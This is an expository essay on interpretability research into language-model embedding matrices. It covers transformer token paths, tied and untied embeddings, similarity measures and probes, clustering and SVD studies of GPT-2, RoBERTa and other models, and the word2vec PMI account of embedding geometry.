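# What a language model's embedding matrix can and cannot show about what the model computes

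## Embedding matrices and the kinds of claim made from them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or short byte sequences. Because the network works on numbers, it first replaces each token in the text with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it looks up in a table called the input embedding matrix, E. A second table, the output matrix U (also called the unembedding), turns the network's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Training sets the numbers in both tables together with the rest of the model's parameters, and they stay fixed afterward.

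Anyone who has downloaded a model can study its embedding matrices without giving it any text. Researchers who do so find many patterns. For example, the names of countries lie close together, and so do words for parts of the body. Researchers disagree about what these patterns show. Country names may cluster only because they occur in similar sentences in the training text. The model may also rely on the cluster when it answers a question about geography, or the cluster may make no difference to any answer. The matrix looks the same in all these cases, so a claim about what the model computes needs evidence beyond the pattern.

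### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out every step of the design in pseudocode. A convenient example is the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors with 768 entries, according to documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

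If "cat" is the fifth token of a text, GPT-2 copies the row for "cat" out of E. These 768 numbers are the token's static embedding, which is the same in every text. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector for the fifth position, because without position information it would treat the text as an unordered bag of words. Many newer models have no such position vector. Google's Gemma 4, for example, encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, according to the model documentation from Facebook Research.

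The sum then passes through twelve layers. Each layer first normalises its input by subtracting the mean of the 768 entries and dividing by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry, or channel, by its own learned gain and adds a learned offset. Unequal gains stretch some channels more than others, so this step can change the angle between two vectors.

Attention comes next and moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the normalised vector for "cat" by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors for "cat" and all earlier tokens by two other matrices to give each token a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the keys' dimension, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of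 the values. The layer combines its heads' outputs and adds the result to the vector for "cat". A feed-forward stage then processes each position separately. It normalises the vector again, expands it, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back to 768 entries and adds the result to the position's vector. After the last layer and one more normalisation, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with every row of U. The results are the logits, the raw scores of the candidate next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

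In symbols, read from right to left, the model is

f = U ∘ F ∘ E,

where F stands for everything between the two tables, including the position information and the final normalisation. E acts on one token at a time and U on one final vector at a time. Only F can combine information from different tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, consider what would remain if F did nothing. The logit for a token b after a token a would be the dot product of b's row in U with a's row in E, and the best such a model could do is to match how often b follows a. In a full transformer the same product survives as one term among many. They suggest that it often covers pairs which no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

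The formula needs some care with certain designs. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in masked words, have an extra nonlinear layer before the output table, as Dar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. That layer belongs to F. The two small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, depart further from the formula. Sebastian Raschka explains in a note on per-layer embeddings that these models look each token up again for every layer, in additional tables, so E is no longer the only place where a token has a fixed vector. Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion parameters with its embeddings and 2.3 billion "effective" ones without the extra tables.

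The tables' share of a model's parameters falls quickly as models get larger. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that both tables together make up 73% of the smallest model in the Pythia family of research models and 9% of the one with 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, E holds 38.6 million of the 124.4 million parameters (31%), according to *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator. That is more than all the attention layers together (28.3 million). *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) puts the embeddings at 170 million of the 270 million parameters in Gemma 3 270M, which Google built for small devices.

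### Tied and untied embeddings

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. Its embeddings are tied, which means that E and U are the same matrix; with two separate matrices it would have 163 million. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying after they found that it improved the predictions of recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. Tying is still common in small models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those with 8 billion or more are untied.

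Tying matters for interpreting E because a tied table serves as both input and output matrix, and training does not weigh the two roles equally. Lopardo and colleagues took a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B and fitted a linear map from each of the untied tables to the tied one. The mean cosine similarity between corresponding vectors (a measure of shared direction, at most 1) was then 0.72 for the untied output table and 0.53 for the untied input table. They also trained a tied model and tracked the sources of the updates to its table. In the first thousand steps, about 70% of the signal came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's signal by five moved the table only slightly towards an input matrix (from 0.216 to 0.222). The two OLMo versions had somewhat different training data, and there was one run of each. But a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern,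 as had Press and Wolf's work on recurrent networks ten years earlier. The apparent input geometry of a tied model is therefore largely that of an output matrix.

### Measures of geometry

A model's embedding geometry consists of the lengths, angles, distances, clusters and main directions of its static embeddings. A made-up table with four tokens and two dimensions is enough to define the usual measures.

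| Token | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 4) | 5 |
| dog | (4, 3) | 5 |
| the | (1, 0) | 1 |
| of | (0, 1) | 1 |

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so "cat" has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, so "cat" and "dog" give 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and runs from −1 to 1. For "cat" and "dog" it is 24/25 = 0.96, and for "the" and "of", which are perpendicular, it is 0.

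A token's nearest neighbour depends on the measure used. The nearest neighbour of "of" is "the" by ordinary distance, at 1.41 compared with 4.24 for "cat", but it is "cat" by cosine similarity, at 0.8. The tutorial *LLM Basics* warns against picturing tokens as points because the logits come from dot products, not distances. If the toy table were a tied model with nothing between lookup and scoring, the logits after "of" would be 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog", 1 for "of" and 0 for "the". Softmax would give "cat" a probability of 0.70. The token "of" scores low even against its own vector because that vector is short.

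Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most. To find them, one first subtracts the mean vector, here (2, 2), which leaves (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The variance of these is 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 at right angles to it, so the first principal component is the diagonal and accounts for 90% of the variation. It also happens to separate the nouns from the function words.

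A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property off a vector. In the toy table, the rule "noun if the two entries add up to more than 4" is a perfect probe for nouns, but "second entry larger than the first" is an equally perfect probe for the meaningless group of "cat" and "of". A straight line can reproduce 14 of the 16 ways to label the four tokens yes or no. With 768 dimensions, a probe can usually fit any labelling of up to 769 tokens, so its score means little until someone tests it on tokens left out of its training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that researchers commonly take a good score to mean that the information is readable or extractable. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the accepted distinction that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it.

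### Six kinds of claim

Claims based on an embedding matrix differ in how far they go beyond the numbers in it. The weakest claim is listed first.

| The claim is about | Example |
|---|---|
| what the matrix looks like | The vectors for country names form a tight cluster. |
| how it was trained | This token hardly ever occurred in the training text. |
| what information can be read from it | A linear probe can tell from a noun's vector whether the noun is plural. |
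| what information the model uses | The model relies on the plural direction when it chooses between "is" and "are". |
| which algorithm the model runs | To add hours on a clock face, the model adds angles. |
| how the model behaves | When a user asks it to repeat this token, the model gives a different word. |

The claims are ordered by their distance from the matrix. A claim lower in the order does not always imply those above it, and it is not always harder to establish. For example, one can find out whether a model repeats a token by asking it to, without inspecting the matrix.

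Published work often covers more than one row. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, report that the token vectors of different models often have similar orientations relative to one another. This finding describes only the matrices. They also study hidden states, which requires running the models. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters as mostly symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 that clearly grouped words by meaning, among them clothing, time zones and family relations. Information about meaning can therefore be read from the embedding matrix. They also conclude that language models understand words by using a kind of lexical store, but the clusters alone do not show that the models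 use this information.

### What it takes to license a claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examine which claims each type of evidence justifies. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations (the vectors computed there for a given input) predict whether the model will refuse, this observation justifies the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. It does not justify the claim that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the answer. If a researcher intervenes by replacing the activations and the rate of refusal changes, this justifies a claim about the effect of that replacement under the conditions tested.

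A claim based on an embedding matrix can be justified in two ways. The first is deduction. If two tokens have identical rows in E, F receives the same input from either, so exchanging one for the other in any text leaves every prediction unchanged. This conclusion about behaviour requires no experiment, but the argument depends on E being the only route by which a token enters the model. It fails for Gemma 4 E2B because that model's extra tables provide another route.

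More often, a claim is well supported given linking assumptions, which are premises about training or architecture that connect the geometry to the claim. For example, a row that still looks like its random starting values suggests that its token was rare in training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) notes the reason, which is that a row of the embedding matrix receives no training signal unless its token appears in the current batch of text. This inference assumes an untied table, because in a tied one the scoring step also adjusts the rows of absent tokens. It also requires some knowledge of the starting values and of any weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters at every step whether or not the token occurs. Finally, training must have gone on long enough. Lopardo and colleagues found that the input vectors of the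 untied OLMo-1B still had a mean cosine similarity of 0.87 with their starting values after 20,000 steps. At that point, many ordinary tokens would look untrained too.

Running the model means passing inputs through its layers to obtain activations or outputs. Computing cosines in E, training a probe on its rows, and multiplying E and U together do not involve running the model. Neither does multiplying E or U with the weights of the layers, which Dar and colleagues call static interpretation, done without forward or backward passes. Changing a row of E to see whether the output changes does involve running the model, and is also an intervention. The researcher Jake Mendel has proposed another intervention, training GPT-2 from scratch with a random embedding table that never changes and measuring how much worse the model becomes.

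### Four positions

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) holds that embedding matrices merit study in their own right, because each vector belongs to a single token and the relations among these fixed weights affect the model's inferences on any text. Others regard the geometry of the embeddings mainly as a record of the training text. This view fits a 2014 observation by Levy and Goldberg, cited by Elhage and colleagues, that many early word embeddings amount to a compressed table of word statistics. Dar and colleagues hold that researchers can translate the layers' weights into the embedding space and so read much more of the model without running it. Joshi and colleagues maintain that claims about mechanism are causal and so require either interventions on a running model or explicit assumptions that can replace them.

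## The case for reading the embedding matrix on its own

Researchers who study the embedding matrix by itself argue first that it is easy to examine. GPT-2 small's matrix takes up only about 154 megabytes, and a laptop can compare every token with every other in minutes. The embedding stage has only 50,257 possible inputs, so a researcher can examine all of them. A researcher studying a deeper layer has to choose test sentences, since there are 2.5 billion possible sequences of just two tokens, and the results may depend on that choice. Each row of the matrix also belongs to a known token, whereas a vector from the middle of the network has no label.

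Jake Mendel argues that the source of a pattern is easier to identify at the embedding stage than in deeper layers. A pattern in a deeper layer may reflect the texts the researcher ran or something the model does with them, and the two are hard to separate. At the embedding stage, the data are single tokens, each with its own probability of occurring, so any further structure must come from the model. Mendel also notes that an exact description of this stage already exists, because every input is one row of the table. That description is unsatisfying, however, because training has plainly stored something in the table that a list of rows does not explain.

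The embedding matrix can also hold much of what a model learns. Both Mendel and Lee et al. cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only a transformer's embeddings, leaving its layers at their random starting values, and still got it to perform algorithmic tasks.

### Lengths and neighbours

The method that needs the least computation is a histogram of vector lengths. *Mapping the semantic void* reports one for GPT-J, an open model that uses the same tokens as GPT-2. Nearly all of GPT-J's vectors lie in a thin shell around the origin, with a mean radius of about 2. Random vectors also form thin shells when they have many dimensions. If each of GPT-J's 4,096 entries per token were an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.031, the average length would be 2, and 95% of the lengths would fall between 1.96 and 2.04. A histogram is therefore informative only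 where it departs from such a baseline, and it ignores the vectors' directions.

To find a token's nearest neighbours, one computes the cosine similarity between its row and every other row, then sorts the results. A person then interprets the ranked list. The procedure returns a list even for tokens that have no meaningful neighbours, so it helps to know which lists to trust. Lee and colleagues propose measuring this by taking a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counting how many principal components it takes to cover 95% of their variation. In GPT-2 medium, the count is 508 for the token "56", whose closest neighbours are other two-digit numbers. For random vectors, it is about 605. For the word fragment "oit", it is 635, and the neighbours ("Ire", "mathemat", "yip") have nothing obvious in common.

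Principal components describe a neighbourhood well only if it is roughly flat and smooth. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* introduces a statistical test of that assumption and applies it to several open models, where the test rejects the assumption at some tokens. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a neighbourhood is smooth, because the test can miss irregularities.

Even a coherent list does not show why its members are close. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives the example of "boat". A model may need to represent that a boat is a vehicle that floats, and that the word is English, starts with "b" and rhymes with "goat". The cosine between two embeddings combines all of these properties into one number. To separate them in Llama-2-7B, the paper uses components inside the model that specialise in copying either meanings or tokens, so its method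 requires more than the embedding matrix.

### The main directions of GPT-2's table

In December 2021 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to learn as much as he could about GPT-2 small from its embedding matrix, its position vectors and the gains in its normalisation steps. He chose not to look at the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or any activations.

One of his tools was singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared extent, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. Each token gets a score on each direction, and a researcher interprets a direction by looking at the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The calculation is the same as for principal components except that it does not subtract the mean vector first. This matters in GPT-2 because the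 mean vector is far larger than it would be for random vectors centred on zero. The first singular direction turned out to be almost exactly the direction of the mean, so it mostly describes where the tokens lie as a group.

The next two directions were easier to interpret. The tokens form two distinct groups when plotted on them, those that begin with a space and those that do not. GPT-2 has separate tokens for thousands of words, such as "cat", depending on whether the word comes at the very start of a text or after a space. The calculation used no token labels, so the matrix alone is enough to show that it encodes this distinction.

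Singular value decomposition can mislead in two ways. It ranks directions by their size in the table, but the gains in the next layer can shrink a large direction or enlarge a small one. It also makes all its directions perpendicular, although the properties that matter may overlap, as they do here. The direction from one group of tokens to the other lies partly along the mean direction, so tokens with a leading space have somewhat shorter vectors.

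### Three candidates for a frequency feature

The researcher noticed channel 138, one of the 768 entries in each vector, because in many layers the normalisation step before the feed-forward stage multiplies it by an unusually large number. Tokens with a high entry in this channel tend to have short vectors and to come early in GPT-2's vocabulary list. Early tokens are usually frequent, since the tokeniser adds common letter sequences first. Using token counts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, the researcher confirmed that the entry in channel 138 rises with frequency.

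He guessed that the model starts from a default prediction, the frequency of each token, and then adjusts it to the context. Channel 138 might store the default. This would be possible because GPT-2 also uses the embedding matrix to score tokens. If the final vector has a positive entry in channel 138, each token's logit rises in proportion to the token's own entry in that channel, so this one entry can make all common tokens more likely at once.

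However, a vector's length and a token's score on the first singular direction also track frequency, so either could be the signal. Common tokens have shorter vectors on average. The three candidates are not independent, because channel 138 contributes a lot to the first singular direction, and a larger score on that direction makes a vector longer. When the researcher published his notes in 2022, he had no figures for how closely the three agree. One disadvantage of length is that normalisation removes a vector's overall size before each attention or feed-forward stage, so size matters directly only on the path that bypasses those stages.

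The embedding matrix doesn't show which of these quantities the model relies on, if any. The model might use one of them while the other two vary along with it. The researcher drew the same conclusion and wrote that the next step would be to examine what the attention and feed-forward blocks do with channel 138.

He also had to run a model to understand some of the rows. A few tokens did not fit the trend between channel 138 and frequency. Some were Chinese or Japanese names of dragons in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, which he identified by giving the tokens to GPT-2 and reading what it wrote. He hoped that researchers would one day be able to work this out from the weights alone. Every row has a known label, but the label gives the token's spelling, which may not reveal what the token stands for.

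Frequency also shapes the embeddings of models that have separate input and output matrices. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* examined Pythia 12B at 153 training checkpoints. The distances between the model's input vectors matched differences in frequency rank increasingly closely throughout training. The paper warns that frequency is hard to separate from other properties, since the most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

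### Two hundred clusters in RoBERTa

GPT-2's main directions reflect spacing and frequency, not meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod looked for meaning in RoBERTa-base with k-means clustering. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens' vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It always produces k groups, whether or not the data contain that many, and puts each token in exactly one.

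With k set to 200, the largest group had 1,524 tokens and the smallest had one. Of the 74 groups the two researchers set aside, 59 consisted entirely of symbols and word fragments. Many of the remaining groups followed capitalisation, word endings or parts of speech. The 67 they listed as semantic include body parts, military terms, smells, and words for dividing things. Some of these show the limits of the method. One group mixes colours with flavours ("orange", "chocolate", "purple", "tomato"), perhaps because some words name both. Another has the same theme but contains capitalised words ("Blue", "Chocolate", "Green"), so words with related meanings were separated by capitalisation.

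Judging by eye whether a group has a theme is subjective, so Grindrod and Grindrod ran a more objective test using published surveys in which people had rated thousands of words on five properties. One property was valence, which is how pleasant a word is. Of the 8,751 tokens with a valence rating, 18% scored below 4, compared with 79% (270 of 340) in the cluster that contains "horrible" and "disgusting". The researchers calculated how probable each cluster's ratings would be if its words were drawn at random from all rated words, and compared the result with 100,000 random draws of the same size. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a property if fewer than about one random draw in 20,000 was as improbable as the cluster's ratings.

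| Property | Tokens with a rating | Sensitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness ("bicycle" is high, "justice" low) | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity (the form resembles the meaning, as in "boom") | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |

Seventy-three clusters were sensitive to at least one property. Chance cannot explain this, because 1,000 tests at such a strict threshold should produce a false alarm only about once in 20 repetitions of the whole study. But a few of the counts are too high, because two of the six taboo clusters contained only one rated word each, and one of the clusters for age of learning contained only five. The two researchers also doubt the result for iconicity. None of the nine clusters that were sensitive to iconicity had an evident connection with it, and short words tend to be more iconic,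 so the clusters may reflect word length.

Grammar is a more serious alternative explanation. The test compares each cluster with random draws from all rated words, so a cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly" would probably look unusually abstract even if the embedding matrix encoded nothing except parts of speech. Grindrod and Grindrod consider it implausible that grammar or word form alone could produce their results. The best support for their view is that some clusters share a part of speech but differ in meaning. For example, one cluster of adjectives is centred on "horrible", "bizarre" and "ridiculous", and another on "incredible", "fantastic" and "remarkable". Grammar cannot explain why these adjectives are in separate clusters.

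### From stored meanings to a lexical store

In the study, Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models use, and still require, a lexical store with semantic information for each word to understand text. By "understand" they mean whatever language models do with words, which need not be what humans do. They are addressing a dispute in the philosophy of language. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a word needs no fixed meaning of its own, because people can work out its meaning each time it is used. François Recanati calls this view meaning eliminativism. The corresponding view of language models, which Grindrod and Grindrod reject, is that static embeddings are placeholders, or carry only grammar and word form, and that the layers supply all the meaning.

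Their data do rule out the placeholder view for RoBERTa-base. Arbitrary codes would not group body parts together, and codes for grammar alone would not separate "horrible" from "fantastic". But some of the stored information is about the world more than the language. The names "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin" share a cluster because the people are politicians, which is not part of what the names mean.

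The claim that the model understands by using this information also assumes that the layers use it and that it contributes to the contextual vectors they compute, while the claim that the model requires it assumes that the model would do worse without it. The study tests none of these assumptions, because it never passes text through RoBERTa. Its opening question is how far a word's static embedding determines its contextual one, but it compares static embeddings only with one another.

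The way models are trained gives the conclusion some support. Apart from the effects of general settings such as weight decay, training changes a row only in ways that should reduce the model's prediction error. Groups of related words therefore probably formed because they helped with prediction at some point, though they may not have helped the way a lexicon would. RoBERTa uses one table for both input and output, and it is trained to fill in blanks. Words for body parts fit many of the same blanks, and giving them similar rows efficiently gives them similar scores. The clusters could have formed for this reason even if the layers made little use of them when reading a text. The data also do not show how much meaning is added by the layers, which have tens of millions of parameters, compared with 768 numbers for each word in the table.

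### Sparse dictionaries

K-means puts "orange" in a single group, although the word names both a colour and a fruit. A sparse dictionary allows for such overlaps. It is a list of directions chosen so that a weighted sum of a few approximates each token's vector. The list usually has more directions than the vectors have dimensions. The vector for "orange" could then combine one direction for colours with another for fruit. Researchers often find the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few active units. The output is the dictionary, the tokens that use each direction, and the remaining approximation error.

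A small reconstruction error is weaker evidence in the embedding matrix than in other layers. Mendel observes that sparse autoencoders do fairly well on embeddings, but that the task is easy because there are so few vectors. A dictionary with one entry for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have no error and explain nothing. Even interpretable entries must be compared with those from randomised vectors to show that they reflect something the model learned.

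Mendel therefore proposed searching exhaustively for the best sparse dictionary, perhaps giving more weight to frequent tokens, to see how small the error gets and whether it shrinks as training goes on. An error that tends to zero would suggest that the vectors are sums of a few features. He also proposed replacing one row of GPT-2's embedding matrix at a time with random numbers and then fine-tuning the model, similar to his proposal to train a model with a frozen random table. If random embeddings do much worse and the dictionary error does not tend to zero, he argues, the table contains important structure that a list of independent directions misses, such as tokens arranged in a circle. His note reports no results for these experiments.

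### Probes and directions of meaning

The methods so far search for patterns without specifying a property in advance. A linear probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen and produces an accuracy and a direction. A forum note by stefanhex explains why that direction may not be the model's own representation of the property.

Suppose that each noun's vector is the sum of two parts. The first is (1, 0) for a plural and (−1, 0) for a singular. The second is a multiple of (1, 1) that increases with the noun's frequency. The best linear probe for plurals subtracts the second entry from the first, because this cancels frequency. The probe's direction is therefore (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the true plural direction, (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to a noun's vector would make the noun more plural but also less frequent. If frequency is unrelated to grammatical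 number, the average plural vector minus the average singular vector gives the correct direction.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* finds directions by a similar subtraction in Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, it subtracts one embedding from the other in ten pairs of opposites, scales the differences to equal length and averages them. It then measures the cosine similarity of 301 other words with each direction and compares the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations range from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

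The scales also correlate with one another in the embeddings much as they do in people's ratings, where things rated as soft also tend to be rated as kind. For Gemma 3 12B, the correlations between pairs of scales in the survey and the corresponding correlations in the embeddings had a correlation of 0.82. Three principal components explained 40 to 55% of the variation in the embeddings across all 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. These results concern what the table encodes. Whether a word's position affects the model's answers was tested by changing the word's row and running the model.

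### Scripts and translations

In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) compared the input embeddings of two multilingual models of similar size, XLM-RoBERTa-XL (3.5 billion parameters) and mT5-XL (3.7 billion). They labelled each token by its writing system or symbol type rather than by language, because many strings belong to several languages ("war" is an English noun and a German verb). For each category, they trained a linear probe on a balanced set of tokens and tested it on held-out tokens. The probes averaged 99.2% accuracy for XLM-RoBERTa and 93.3% for mT5.

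The models differed more in their tokens' nearest neighbours. A token's 50 nearest neighbours came from an average of 1.64 categories in XLM-RoBERTa and 7.61 in mT5. The neighbours of "Nike" included Adidas, Sony, BMW and Ferrari in XLM-RoBERTa, and the name "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script in mT5. Researchers had spent years trying to align word vectors across languages, usually with bilingual dictionaries. mT5's training produced such an alignment without parallel texts or any objective that rewarded translation.

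Wen-Yi and Mimno call their work descriptive and do not claim to know why the models differ, since architecture, training method and training text all vary between them. One possible factor is tying, the use of one table for both input and output. XLM-RoBERTa's table is tied, and the model has to fill in blanks with words in the right language, which favours keeping languages apart. mT5 has a separate output table, so its input table does not need to keep languages apart for this purpose. Two models are too few to test this explanation.

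They also suggest that the shared space in mT5 could explain cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another. The geometry is consistent with this but does not establish it. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) describes a later experiment by Kautsar and Koto (2025), who aligned the embeddings of 13 low-resource languages with English in a multilingual version of BERT. The model became better at classification tasks. Deliberate alignment can therefore help a model, but the experiment does not show that mT5 benefits from the alignment it developed on its own.

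### Recent studies of larger models

Studies of newer models have confirmed that their tables encode meaning, and have shown more precisely what kind. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* compared distances between word vectors in Pythia 12B with human judgements. The correlation was 0.56 for judgements of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 for relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, had correlations of 0.59 and 0.50. Words close together in Pythia's table are thus mostly words of the same kind, and much less often words that belong to the same topic. Most of this structure appeared within the first 15% of training.

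Results from one model do not always hold for others in the same family. Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarities among the same 20,000 tokens in different Llama 3 models. The similarities in the output tables agreed closely across sizes, but those in the larger models' untied input tables agreed poorly with those in the input tables of other sizes. A pattern in the input table of one large model may therefore be specific to that model.

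Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, makes perhaps the boldest recent case for reading the weights alone. Five lines of code apply singular value decomposition to a model's output matrix and print the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that matrix holds about 0.5% of the parameters. The top tokens for the first direction are punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the", and those for later directions include software terms, Chinese characters and numbers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the tightest groups consist of Korean characters. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest group contains English words in old spellings, such as "itſelf" with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. The mean cosine similarity within that group is 0.88.

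Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitised historical books. But a tight group can also form when tokens are rare in the training text. If a token is rarely the correct next token, training keeps pushing its output row away from the model's final vectors, and rare tokens that receive the same push can end up close together. The old spellings may have been common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. The output matrix alone does not show whether they were common or rare in the training text.

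The method also has technical gaps. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens are as relevant as the highest-scoring ones, but the code prints only the highest. The decomposition also leaves out the learned gains that rescale the components of the final vector just before scoring. A direction affects the output only if the layers produce final vectors with a component along it, and the matrix alone doesn't show whether they do.

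Miyashita's comparison of two versions of the same model is better supported. Some groups in Qwen2.5-1.5B contain words that Miyashita considers too offensive to print. These groups appear in both the base model and the version further trained to follow instructions, so they must have come from the original training. Miyashita recommends the method as a safety check before release, but how likely a model is to write such words also depends on the final vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the output matrix is almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions, even though only the instruction-tuned version has learned to follow instructions.

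## The case that embedding geometry records the training text

Linguists have long held that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings. A program that only counted which words occur near each other would therefore place "Monday" close to "Tuesday", even though it couldn't answer questions about the calendar. On one view of language models, the embedding matrix is largely a compressed version of such counts, so a cluster in it is more direct evidence about the training text than about the model.

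The clearest support comes from word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013. In terms of the formula f = U ∘ F ∘ E, word2vec has two tables but no F, so it has no layers. Yet its vectors form clusters of related words, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that simple arithmetic on them captures analogies. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen".

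### What word2vec's training computes

Word2vec gives every word two vectors, a word vector w for when it is the current word and a context vector c for when it is a neighbour. The usual version, skip-gram with negative sampling, goes through the text one word at a time. For each neighbour within a few positions of the current word, it raises the dot product w·c, then draws k words at random and lowers the dot products of their context vectors with w.

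In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process would settle. Let #(w,c) be the number of times a word and a neighbour occur as a pair, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each of them, and |D| the number of all pairs. The text raises the dot product #(w,c) times, and random sampling lowers it about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

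#(w,c) · log σ(w·c) + k · (#(w)·#(c)/|D|) · log σ(−w·c),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

w·c = log( #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ) − log k.

The first term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Ski" is the word in 1,000 of them, and "December" and "August" are each the neighbour in 10,000. By chance, "ski" would occur 10 times with each month.

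| Neighbour of "ski" | Expected | Observed | PMI | Best w·c for k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 10 | 40 | log 4 = 1.39 | −0.22 |
| August | 10 | 5 | log 0.5 = −0.69 | −2.30 |

If "snow" and "ski" have the same PMI with every neighbour, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the vectors for "snow" and "ski" must then be identical. Word2vec therefore places words together when they share neighbours, even if the words never occur near each other.

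The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently. With fewer dimensions, training fits frequent pairs more closely at the expense of rare ones. On a Wikipedia text with 189,533 different words and k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec ended 36% away from the best possible value of its objective with 500 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000. They also made word vectors without training a network, by counting pairs, computing a version of PMI with the negative values set to zero, and compressing the resulting table with singular value decomposition. These vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity but worse on analogies.

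A transformer's embeddings are trained through layers that respond to much more than pairs of words, so they are not simply a factorised table of PMI. For transformers, the theory is therefore only a hypothesis, and researchers have tested it on several kinds of words.

### Why months form a circle

In large models' representations, the months of the year lie on a circle and historical years lie along a smooth curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace both shapes to a symmetry in how often words occur together. The association between two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and August do.

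A made-up example with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. Each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of the two seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite one.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

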